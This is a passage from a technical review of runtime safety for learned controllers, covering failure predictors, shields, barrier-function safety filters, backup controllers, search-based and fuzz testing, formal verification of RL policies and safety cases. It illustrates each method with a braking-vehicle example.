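The newest failure predictors are for robots that work from camera images, mostly with policies trained on demonstrations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* predicts a failure only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain at the same time, and it needs no recorded failures. To measure familiarity, it trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on successful runs, and the copy is poor for unfamiliar observations. To measure uncertainty, it samples many action plans and calculates their entropy. Variance would be misleading, because a robot that could equally well pick up either of two blocks produces very different plans even when it is working properly.

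The 91% detection rate mentioned earlier came with false alarms in 35% of successful runs, although the thresholds were set for rates of 1% to 10%. Those thresholds limit false alarms at each step, not over a whole run. Stricter thresholds, for which the paper proves a limit per run, reduced false alarms to 16% and detection to 72%. For the two tasks on real robots, the calibration used only ten successful runs, too few for the usual conformal rule to support a limit below 1 in 11. The paper also reports that adding up scores from the start of a run detected failures mainly because failed runs last longer, so the alarm came late.

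*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which the scene still looks normal but the next action will cause a failure. A detector is trained on images from successful and failed runs. In a failed run, the target risk rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to label the moment of failure. A second network takes the robot's planned actions and the detector's internal summary of the current image, and predicts what the summary will be after those actions. The detector then rates the risk of the predicted summary as if it came from a real image. An alarm goes off if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

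The main score combines accuracy and speed. It is the average of two numbers, the share of successful runs with no false alarm and the mean fraction of each failed run that remained after the alarm. A missed failure counts as zero. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores about 0.5.

| Policy and simulated tasks | Best earlier monitor | Present image only | Predicted future only | Both |
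|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 |
| π₀.₅, RoboTwin | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 |

The predictor and detector together beat the best earlier monitor in every row of the results table. But adding the predictor improves on the detector alone, which rates only the present image, by just 0.005 to 0.014, often within the variation between repeated trials. Liu and colleagues make the planned actions seem more important by using a poor baseline, a predictor trained without them. On OpenVLA, that predictor brings the score down from 0.683 to 0.520, but the detector alone scores 0.671 without receiving the actions either. The small gain from looking ahead fits the finding of Mittag and colleagues that knowing the action added little on average.

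On a real robot, ReAP had the highest score for stacking plates (0.818) and picking up cubes (0.718). For folding cloth it scored 0.603, behind the 0.624 of SAFE, a classifier that uses the policy's internal values. Looking ahead added 14 milliseconds to the policy's own 67. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so the tests don't show whether a warning came early enough to prevent the failure.

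## Acting on an alarm: shields, safety filters and backup controllers

An alarm can prevent a collision only if enough time remains to act on it. Suppose a fault starts while the braking vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle. Stopping takes 25 m, which leaves 35 m, or 1.75 seconds, to detect the fault and switch to a safe action. A detector that needs 20 steps takes 1 second if each step lasts 0.05 seconds. With the 0.1-second steps used so far, it takes 2 seconds, and by then the vehicle is 20 m from the obstacle and can't stop in time.

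Slow actuators also reduce the time left for detection. A vehicle with the wheeled loader's 1.3-second delay would have less than half a second. The worn brakes from the earlier example reduce the 1.75 seconds available at 20 m/s to 1.3. At 30 m/s, even perfect brakes leave only about 0.1 seconds.

When the designer can describe a danger in advance, a program can avoid the detection delay by checking each action before the plant carries it out. This check requires the set of states from which the plant can still avoid an unsafe one.

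### Computing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes these states before the agent starts. The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the plant with a finite number of states. The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real plant might do. The computation treats control as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the controller chooses an action. It removes every state that breaks the rule, then keeps removing states in which no action is sure to avoid those already removed, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, where the controller can stay safe indefinitely. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of this region.

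Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A monitor that only checked for overflow would allow it at 95.

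For the braking vehicle, the winning region is the set of states where the distance is at least the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, the shield allows both actions when the distance is 60 m, but at 26 m it blocks holding the speed.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works for a trained policy that can't be retrained. In a simulation of a car driving around a block, the shield took 2 seconds to compute and the shielded agent never crashed, while an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training.

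The guarantee holds only if the model covers the plant's real behaviour. If the plant violates the model, the game counts as won by the controller and the shield stops blocking actions. Suppose the model assumes that every braking step reduces the speed by 0.8 m/s, but worn brakes reduce it by only 0.6 m/s. The first braking step would then disable the shield when the vehicle needs it. A designer could use the violation as an alarm, or choose a model that allows for braking as weak as 5 m/s². With that model, however, the shield would keep a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s 40 m from the obstacle instead of 25 m.

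### Looking a limited number of steps ahead

The number of states in the game grows exponentially with the number of variables. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by analysing only the near future, while the agent is still carrying out its previous decision. A model checker calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the next h steps for each action. The shield allows an action with risk p if

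δp ≤ p*,

where p* is the risk of the safest action and δ is a setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and a safest action that carries a 1% risk, actions with a risk of up to 2% are allowed. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a choice.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. An agent trained and run with the shield won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained and run without it won 54. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. At 20 steps the worst case was about 3 seconds, and near 30 steps even the average exceeded 10 seconds. The method gives no limit on computing time, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait. A car cannot wait, and it takes 25 steps to stop from 20 m/s, although a single car and a stationary obstacle would be much easier to analyse than two snakes.

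An agent trained with a shield also needs it after training, because it never experiences collisions and so has little reason to learn to avoid them. In another version of the game, an agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games when it played without one, while an agent trained with a shield won only 698. With the shield on, they won 913 and 906 respectively. Penalising the shielded agent during training for each blocked action raised its wins without the shield from 698 to 776 at best.

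*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield that looks ahead without a written model, by running the game's emulator forward from the current state. The shield picks the agent's most preferred action among those that can be continued safely for a fixed number of steps. The full version of the paper lists 43 safety properties, such as not letting a gun overheat, and tests seven agents from 30 starting points each. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, and only four properties held for all of them.

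With a look-ahead of five steps, the two shielded agents satisfied all the "shallow" properties, those whose violation a player can still prevent within the last ten frames. But for one of the agents, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run, with or without the shield. In the bowling game, the throw that misses all the pins happens hundreds of frames before the miss. Looking that far ahead is impractical, because 18 possible actions already give up to 1.9 million five-step sequences.

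A five-step shield would be just as useless for the braking vehicle. It would let the vehicle hold 20 m/s until the obstacle was less than 10 m away, because from any farther away the vehicle could not hit it within five steps. A shield has to look ahead for at least as long as the slowest recovery takes.

A physical plant has no emulator that can try out an action and then undo it. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a world model, a network that learns to predict the results of actions. It also trains a backup policy that takes over if the world model predicts a violation, and other networks that estimate the danger beyond the last predicted step. The shield therefore doesn't need a ready-made model, but the learned model's prediction errors now affect it.

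### Changing an action as little as possible

A shield for the braking vehicle does nothing until 26 m and then demands full braking. If the brakes can apply any force up to the maximum, a filter can intervene earlier and more gently. It uses a barrier function h, which is zero or more in every state from which the vehicle can stay safe. For the vehicle, h is the distance minus the stopping distance,

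h = d − v²/16,

and the filter limits how fast h may fall. The condition is that h must not decrease by more than κh per second, where κ is a constant that the designer chooses. As h approaches zero, the permitted decrease does too, so h never becomes negative.

With a deceleration of b, h falls at a rate of v(1 − b/8). The condition therefore becomes

b ≥ 8(1 − κh/v).

If the policy's command satisfies this, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the smallest b that does. With κ = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, h is 35 at 60 m and the filter requires no braking. It starts to act at 45 m. At 35 m, h is 10 and the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or more, so the filter replaces a command of 1 m/s² with 4 m/s² and leaves a command of 5 m/s² unchanged. At 25 m it requires the full 8 m/s².

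The early start helps when the brakes are worse than the filter assumes. Suppose wear limits them to 6 m/s² and the policy never brakes by itself. The shield starts braking at 26 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. With the filter, it hits the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s.

The drawback is unnecessary interference. A policy that brakes fully at 30 m is safe with good brakes, yet the filter starts overriding it at 45 m. Setting κ = 4 would prevent the filter from interfering with this policy, but it would also remove most of the protection against worn brakes.

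Finding a suitable h is the hard part for more complicated machines. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that allows only affine barrier functions, which have straight boundaries and are easy to compute but overly cautious. The vehicle's true boundary is a curve. During full braking from 30 m/s, the vehicle at first travels 3.75 m for each 1 m/s of speed it loses, so a straight boundary that is valid up to 30 m/s has to be set at 3.75 m of distance per m/s. At 20 m/s that is 75 m, three times the stopping distance.

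### Handing over and handing back

The Simplex architecture keeps the learned policy in control until the plant is about to leave the region in which a simpler, verified controller can keep it safe. Then the simpler controller takes over completely. As Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues point out, this interferes more than a shield, which lets the agent choose among all the safe actions. A related method, model predictive shielding, doesn't need to compute the whole region in advance. Before each action, it uses simulation to check whether the backup controller could still bring the plant from the resulting state to a permanently safe one.

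The backup controller determines how much time the monitor has. A backup that brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it has to take over at 50 m instead of 25 m. This cuts the 1.75 seconds from the start of this section to half a second. An alarm from a violation predictor can also trigger the switch, as in Mosaic, but it has to come before the same boundary.

The system also needs a rule for when the backup returns control to the policy. If the backup takes over when h falls to 2 m and hands back as soon as h is above 2 m, a little sensor noise is enough to switch control back and forth, and the policy might hold its speed for another step each time it regains control. The usual remedy is a gap between the two thresholds, for example taking over at 2 m and handing back at 5 m. During full braking towards a stationary obstacle, h stays constant because the distance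 and the stopping distance shrink equally fast. The backup therefore keeps control until the vehicle has stopped, 2 m from the obstacle. If the obstacle is another car that drives off, h rises and the policy resumes control.

A task policy may perform badly when it resumes control after a safety filter has intervened. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a filter on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The filter's safety policy pulled the arm back from the vase, and control returned to the task policy once the danger had passed. But more runs ended with the task unfinished, because the task policy had never learned to continue from such positions.

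### Filters learned from camera images

Nobody can write down a stopping distance for a bag of sweets that a robot might spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn the whole filter from recordings. A world model compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts the next z for a given action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative if something has already gone wrong. The safety value V then satisfies

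V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. In words, V is the worst value of ℓ that will still occur if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative V means that failure is already unavoidable. If ℓ were simply the distance to the obstacle, V for the braking vehicle would be the distance left after a full stop, the same h as before.

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns V and a safety policy together inside the world model, so this step requires no further accidents. During operation, the filter predicts the result of the next proposed action. If V is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety policy chooses the action.

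On a real robot arm, the filter supervised a policy that had learned a risky way of lifting an open bag of sweets. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. Both policies had learned from demonstrations, but the filter needs only the proposed action and would work the same way for a reinforcement learning agent.

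Other filters are more intrusive. In a simulated task, Nakamura and colleagues compared theirs with one that estimates the probability of a future violation:

| Filter | Completed safely | Violation | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety value V | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the risk threshold prevented few violations and left the robot doing almost no work. With 50 runs per row, the difference between 20% and 22% is too small to be meaningful, but the difference in completed tasks is clear.

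The method still depends on recorded failures. The 1,300 recordings for the real arm included 150 in which someone spilled sweets on purpose, and causing failures deliberately would be impractical with cars. Each new safety rule also requires training a new V. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this limitation by making the rule an input that an operator can change during operation. Most recently, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) moves from arms to walking robots, testing camera-based and laser-based filters on a Unitree G1 that has to walk around a bin.

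### When the filter's model is wrong

Nakamura and colleagues also tested their filter on bags it had not been trained on. It worked on bags of the same sweets in other colours, but failed to prevent spills with a different brand, whose bags were stiffer and whose contents had a different weight. The stiffer bags changed how the plant responded in a way the world model had not learned, whereas a new colour changes only the image.

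A safety filter can treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous and steer the agent away from them. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to predict the next latent state and count strong disagreement among them as a failure. In 1,000 simulated runs of pulling a block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the plain one, and left 8% of tasks unfinished instead of 1%. A variant with a cruder measure of disagreement reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of tasks unfinished.

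Disagreement can stay low even when all the networks are wrong, as it apparently did in PEDM. In a simulation by Cao and Bansal, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. All the networks made the same mistake, so the filter detected nothing unusual and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal therefore use the prediction error. After each step, they measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new image. They derive a radius from recent errors, and the filter uses the lowest V among states within that radius of the next predicted state. The radius grows with the errors, so the filter rarely intervenes while predictions are accurate but becomes more conservative as they worsen.

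They tested this on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs with four filters. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the others. The extra search raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a loop that runs 15 times a second.

The accompanying guarantee is weak. With the settings for the real arm, it ensures that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of the steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that it doesn't limit the number of failures.

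Correcting the filter's estimate of the present state is not enough when the braking vehicle has worn brakes, because V is still computed for good brakes over the rest of the manoeuvre. Worn brakes make the predicted speed after one step too low by 0.2 m/s. Allowing for an error of this size in the present speed reduces h by only 0.5 m at 20 m/s, but the vehicle needs 8 m more to stop. A detector of changed dynamics could trigger a switch to a second filter built for weaker brakes, but this would help only if the policy had braked before the emergency.

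The survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes another fallback, called Justified Speculative Control. As long as the plant behaves as the model predicts, the agent may take only actions proved safe. When the plant departs from the model, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may try other actions to get back to states the model covers. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

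### How interventions affect the monitor

Engineers usually set a monitor's threshold on runs without interventions. Once a filter or backup controller is active, the plant visits other states. For example, the policy that always stopped 5 m from the obstacle had recorded distances of 5 to 100 m. The backup controller in the earlier example stops the vehicle safely at 2 m, but a box monitor built from the recordings would raise an alarm because 2 m is outside its range. ACTI's step-by-step normalisation has a similar problem, because every intervention delays the rest of the run.

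Cao and Bansal acknowledge a limitation of their guarantee, which is that it assumes new runs resemble the calibration runs. This may no longer be true if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. Seo and colleagues make a similar assumption when they set their threshold.

If the monitor also triggers the interventions, its false alarms can cause more false alarms. When Cao and Bansal ran Seo and colleagues' filter on the globe task with a mismatched world model, it had the fewest failures of any filter. But it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and calling the safety policy, which moved the arm into more unfamiliar states until the robot stalled. The tomato tests could not reveal this because they replayed recorded actions instead of letting a policy react to the interventions.

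Cao and Bansal consider an unfinished task much less serious than a failure, since the robot can try again. That is reasonable for a robot arm next to a vase, but a car that stops on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause an accident.

Designers can reduce the mismatch by calibrating the monitor on runs with the filter active. But if the monitor triggers the filter, changing the monitor's threshold also changes when the filter intervenes, and therefore which states the plant visits. One round of calibration may not be enough.

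Successful interventions also hide the outcomes that a violation predictor is supposed to learn. Suppose a predictor raises 100 alarms, and the backup controller prevents the 60 collisions that would have followed. The log then contains 100 alarms and no collisions, so an engineer can't tell which alarms were justified, and a predictor retrained on it would learn that those states are safe. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues could measure how unsafe their agents were only by switching the shield off, which is possible in a game of Snake. For a real vehicle, the engineer would have to replay the situations in a simulator without the backup controller, and the accuracy of the result would depend on the simulator.

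## Testing and verifying whole episodes before deployment

A simulated collision causes no physical damage, so engineers can look for episodes that end in one before the agent controls a real machine. Some methods search for such episodes, and others try to prove that none exist.

### From an input to an episode

A typical test of a classifier changes an image slightly and checks whether the label changes. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the equivalent for agents as step-wise verification, which checks whether the policy chooses an unsafe action in any of a set of similar states. Suppose the braking vehicle must brake whenever the obstacle is within 30 m. A policy can obey this rule in every state and still crash, because a vehicle moving at 30 m/s has to start braking 56 m from the obstacle. To find the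 right rule, an engineer has to work out what happens over the next four seconds, which a step-wise check leaves out.

Multi-step verification asks about trajectories instead. If X₀ is the set of possible start states and U the set of unsafe states, the requirement is

sₜ ∉ U for every s₀ in X₀ and every t ≥ 0.

Disturbances such as wind gusts or sensor errors can produce many trajectories from the same start state, and the safety requirement applies to all of them.

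Running episodes from random start states is the simplest test, but it is slow when failures are rare. If one episode in 10,000 fails, a tester needs about 30,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With a driving simulator that takes 18 seconds per episode, those runs take about six days.

### Searching for episodes that fail

A year before SMARLA, *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presented STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for failures. The algorithm starts with recorded episodes, keeps the most promising ones, combines and alters them, and repeats the process for up to ten generations.

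The search uses three scores to favour episodes with a low total reward, episodes that a random forest predicts are likely to fail, and episodes in which the agent was unsure, with similar probabilities for its top two actions. The forest uses the same lists of visited Q-value groups as SMARLA. The reward is the least dependable score, because a car that skips a stop sign arrives sooner and may earn more reward. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) adds that a well-trained agent's rewards stay high almost everywhere, so they give the search little guidance.

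To combine two episodes, STARLA cuts both at states in the same Q-value group and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. To alter an episode, it changes one state slightly, such as the pole's angle, and runs the agent from there. A joined episode may be physically impossible, so STARLA runs the final candidates in the simulator and discards those that the agent won't follow. When the agent departs from the planned actions, STARLA gives it the planned state instead of the simulator's actual state. Zolfagharian and colleagues consider this acceptable because real sensors are imperfect too, and because in Cart-Pole the cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in 94% of cases. Cosine distance is a lenient measure because it ignores the length of the state vector, so doubling every number in a state gives a distance of zero. Some of the failures may therefore depend on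 an unrealistic sensor error.

The table compares STARLA with random testing for the same number of executed episodes. The second row for each task includes the roughly 1,500 random episodes that STARLA needs to start with.

| Task | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole, with starting episodes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
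| Mountain-Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain-Car, with starting episodes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

The gain is between 11% and 32%. However, both agents performed poorly, failing in a third of the random Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of the random Mountain-Car episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures from agents in real use, and they concede that random testing might work better where simulation is fast.

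### When random testing is hard to beat

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) tested that concession. They ran random testing and five fuzzers, which generate large numbers of unusual test cases, for 12 hours each on the same hardware. The agents failed in only 1% to 7% of random episodes. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes over five trials, where a "crash" includes failing to finish in time.

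| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers on the first two tasks and two of them on CARLA. Much of this is because random testing is faster. On MountainCar, it ran about 627,000 episodes, while CureFuzz, which also has to train a network, ran 86,000. The CARLA simulator is slow, so every method ran roughly 2,000 episodes there, and guiding the search mattered more.

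MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, but on CARLA they fell into only two groups of similar trajectories, compared with about six for random testing. Two crashes count as distinct if either the start or the trajectory differs at all, so a high count can come largely from one weakness found repeatedly. MDPFuzz's crash counts on CARLA also varied between trials by more than half their average.

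The most recent study works with a much smaller budget. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, allow each method only 50 simulator runs. They train a world model on the log of the agent's training, including every observation and action. Given a start configuration, such as the layout of a car park, the model imagines several complete episodes. For each one it calculates

s = Σₜ Sₜ₋₁ dₜ yₜ,

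where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode is still running after step t − 1, dₜ is the probability that it then ends at step t, and yₜ is the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure. If an episode has a 20% chance of ending at the first step, with yₜ = 0.5, and otherwise ends at the second, with yₜ = 0.1, then s is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The average over the imagined episodes ranks the configurations.

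Imagining the episode improved predictions of the finished agent's failures. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.83 on the three tasks, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the best model that predicted the outcome directly from the configuration. In 50 runs, the best version of DreamTest found 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 in humanoid balancing and 12.2 in driving. The best competing searches found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant.

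For parking, random testing found an average of only 0.5 failures in 50 runs, so the search helped a great deal. MDPFuzz also averaged 0.5, because it has to run every candidate in the simulator and 50 runs are too few for it to learn anything. The gain in driving is smaller than it looks. About 12.8% of the logged driving configurations make the fully trained agent fail, so 50 random configurations should produce about six failures if they are as hard as the logged ones. The best competing search found barely more than that.

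Xu and colleagues also found two problems that inflate earlier results. First, training logs include failures from when the agent was still learning. When they reran the parking configurations with the finished agent, more than half of the recorded failures disappeared. Second, searches that start from known failures can return the same failures, which are then counted again.

Searching for failures could supply the unsafe episodes that a violation predictor such as SMARLA needs. Kang and colleagues trained safety monitors on the crashes their fuzzers found and report that accuracy typically exceeded 95%, even on crashes found by a different fuzzer. But a search is designed to find failures, so a monitor trained on its results will overestimate the probability of a violation unless the designer corrects for how rare failures are in normal operation.

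### Tracing a failure to the decision that caused it

A failing episode shows when the harm occurred, but the mistake that caused it often came much earlier. Once the braking vehicle is too close to stop in time, its last actions can all be correct, so an engineer who examined only those would find nothing to fix.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) defines the point where the mistake happens. A bad state is one from which every policy eventually reaches an unsafe state. A boundary state is one that isn't bad but has at least one action that can lead to a bad state. When the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, being 24 m from the obstacle is a bad state and being 26 m away is a boundary state.

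A search program can find boundary states without using the agent. In the video game Super Mario Bros., the program tries actions one after another and backs up whenever the character dies. Once it finds a way through the level, the places where it had to back up mark the boundary states along that route. Since the game may respond differently each time, the program repeats each action. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions, rounded up, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9.

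The tester then puts the agent into each boundary state and lets it play for 40 steps. An agent with only two actions, running and jumping to the right, died in about 10% of these tests, and the agent with the most actions died in about 38%. Starting the agent a few steps before or after a boundary state revealed further failures. Across all stages of training, agents with higher rewards tended to die less often (a correlation of −0.7), but judging agents by reward alone would have missed some unsafe ones. Tappler and colleagues don't compare their method with random testing. The boundary states also lie on the program's route, and an agent that takes another route might never visit them.

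The same definition helps explain a recorded failure. Once a state is bad, every later state in the episode is bad too, so an engineer can restart the simulator halfway through the episode with a good backup controller, see whether it avoids the collision, and keep halving the remaining interval. In a deterministic simulator, nine restarts are enough to find the decisive step among 500. But the result depends on the backup controller. At 30 m/s, a backup that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 112 m to stop, so the engineer would blame a decision made 56 m too early.

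Kang and colleagues apply a similar check to the start of an episode. They count a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completes the task from the same start. This excludes tests that no agent could pass, but also some that are just too hard for the second policy, which failed in 2.5% of random CARLA episodes.

Zolfagharian and colleagues instead train decision trees to find patterns that failing episodes share. One rule for Cart-Pole predicts a failure if the episode visits two groups of states and never visits a third. In the first two, the cart is close to the right-hand edge and the pole leans far to the right, so the agent can only keep the pole up by driving the cart over the edge. In the third, the cart still has room and the pole is nearly upright. The rule therefore suggests that the agent missed an earlier chance to straighten the pole.

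The rules for Cart-Pole had a median precision and recall of almost 99%, but the data may have made the task too easy. The failing episodes came from STARLA and the safe ones from random runs, so a tree could score well partly by separating episodes by source.

### Proving that no episode fails

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) presents the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a plant safe for unlimited time.

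The program starts with the set X₀ of all possible start states. From this it calculates a set X₁ that contains every state the policy and plant can reach in one step, then X₂, and so on. The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the program encloses them in simpler, slightly larger ones. It stops when a new set lies entirely inside the sets it has already calculated, because no later step can lead anywhere new. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe forever. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because that state may lie in the extra space that the simpler shape added. The program may also never reach a set that adds nothing new.

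Whether this works depends on the choice of shape. Take two cars on a straight road, where the agent controls the rear one. Boxes, the same shapes as in a box monitor, limit each car's position separately. They allow the rear car's most forward position together with the front car's most backward one, so the proof fails because of a collision that can't happen. Octagons rule out this combination by also limiting the difference between the positions. But they still limit each car's position along the road, so every step produces a new set as the cars keep driving. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a shape by hand that limits the distance between the cars but not their positions on the road.

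To find how far a set extends in a given direction, the program solves an optimisation problem that contains the whole network. Each neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs adds a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, so large networks are difficult. The networks in the experiments had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 32 for the bouncing ball. The table shows how many trained agents the program proved safe within 300 seconds.

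| Plant | State variables | Proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Two cars | 6 | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Two cars, small sensor error | 6 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart and pole, 0.001 s steps | 4 | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, 0.02 s steps | 4 | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

A sensor error of at most 0.05 units reduced the number of safety proofs for the two cars from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a few agents remain safe with the error, but the other 17 may have been too hard to prove safe in time.

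A proof also covers only what the model and the safety requirement describe. For the cart and pole, Bacci and colleagues removed the limits of the track and checked only the pole's angle, so their proof would not rule out the failures that STARLA looks for. The published start conditions for the two cars also allow a collision that no agent could avoid. The rear car can start 30 m behind the front one and 8 m/s faster, but at the stated braking of 1 m/s² it would close 32 m before matching the front car's speed. The experiments therefore presumably used other values.

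A proof that assumes good brakes does not apply to the braking vehicle once its brakes are worn. A designer could allow for weaker brakes, as with a shield, but the larger sets would make a proof harder to find. Once computed, the sets could also serve as a monitor. If the model is right, the plant never leaves them, so an accurate measurement outside them shows that the model is wrong.

Later work extends such proofs to other kinds of policy. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handles policies that choose actions at random, by bounding the probability of each action over a fixed number of steps. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains policies to be easier to verify. It divides a long horizon into phases, starting each phase from the result of the previous one, and can assign different policies to different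 start states.

Marzari and colleagues still call scalability the main bottleneck for proofs about whole trajectories. The tools for these proofs have no standard benchmarks, so there is no agreed figure for the largest network or plant they can handle. Tools that check one step at a time are much more mature. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the states in which the policy chose an unsafe action, while approximate methods found about 90% of them in 0.3 to 13 seconds. A designer could use such a map to see where a shield is needed, but it leaves out states where a crash is already certain even though the policy acts correctly.

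### Building a safety case for an agent

Tests and proofs become useful to the people who must approve a machine when they are part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its purpose. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that conventional safety standards have traditionally failed to address the special features of machine learning. They cite a 2017 analysis that proposed changes to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to accommodate machine learning. Because of its age, that analysis is weak evidence about the standard's current text.

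*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes six stages for building a safety case, from defining safety requirements to deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the team can return to an earlier stage if a check fails. Imrie and colleagues explain that the guidance was made for supervised learning and does not directly apply to agents, so they adapt it as AMLAS-RL.

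The first difference is in the requirements. Engineers can state how many false positives and false negatives are acceptable for an object detector, but they seldom know which of an agent's actions is safe in each state. The agent's requirements therefore have to describe whole sequences of steps and are largely the same as those for the complete machine.

Unlike a classifier, an agent has no fixed dataset to divide into training and test sets. In AMLAS-RL, the team instead writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The original criteria for good data apply to the simulator, which has to reproduce the plant's behaviour and cover the conditions of use. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, who could otherwise tune the agent to pass it.

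The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. These are the results:

| Check | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
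| Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The agent met all three requirements except in trials that began near the obstacle, where it missed two of them. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the planning stage. The example shows why testers should deliberately choose difficult starting conditions, as STARLA and DreamTest do automatically.

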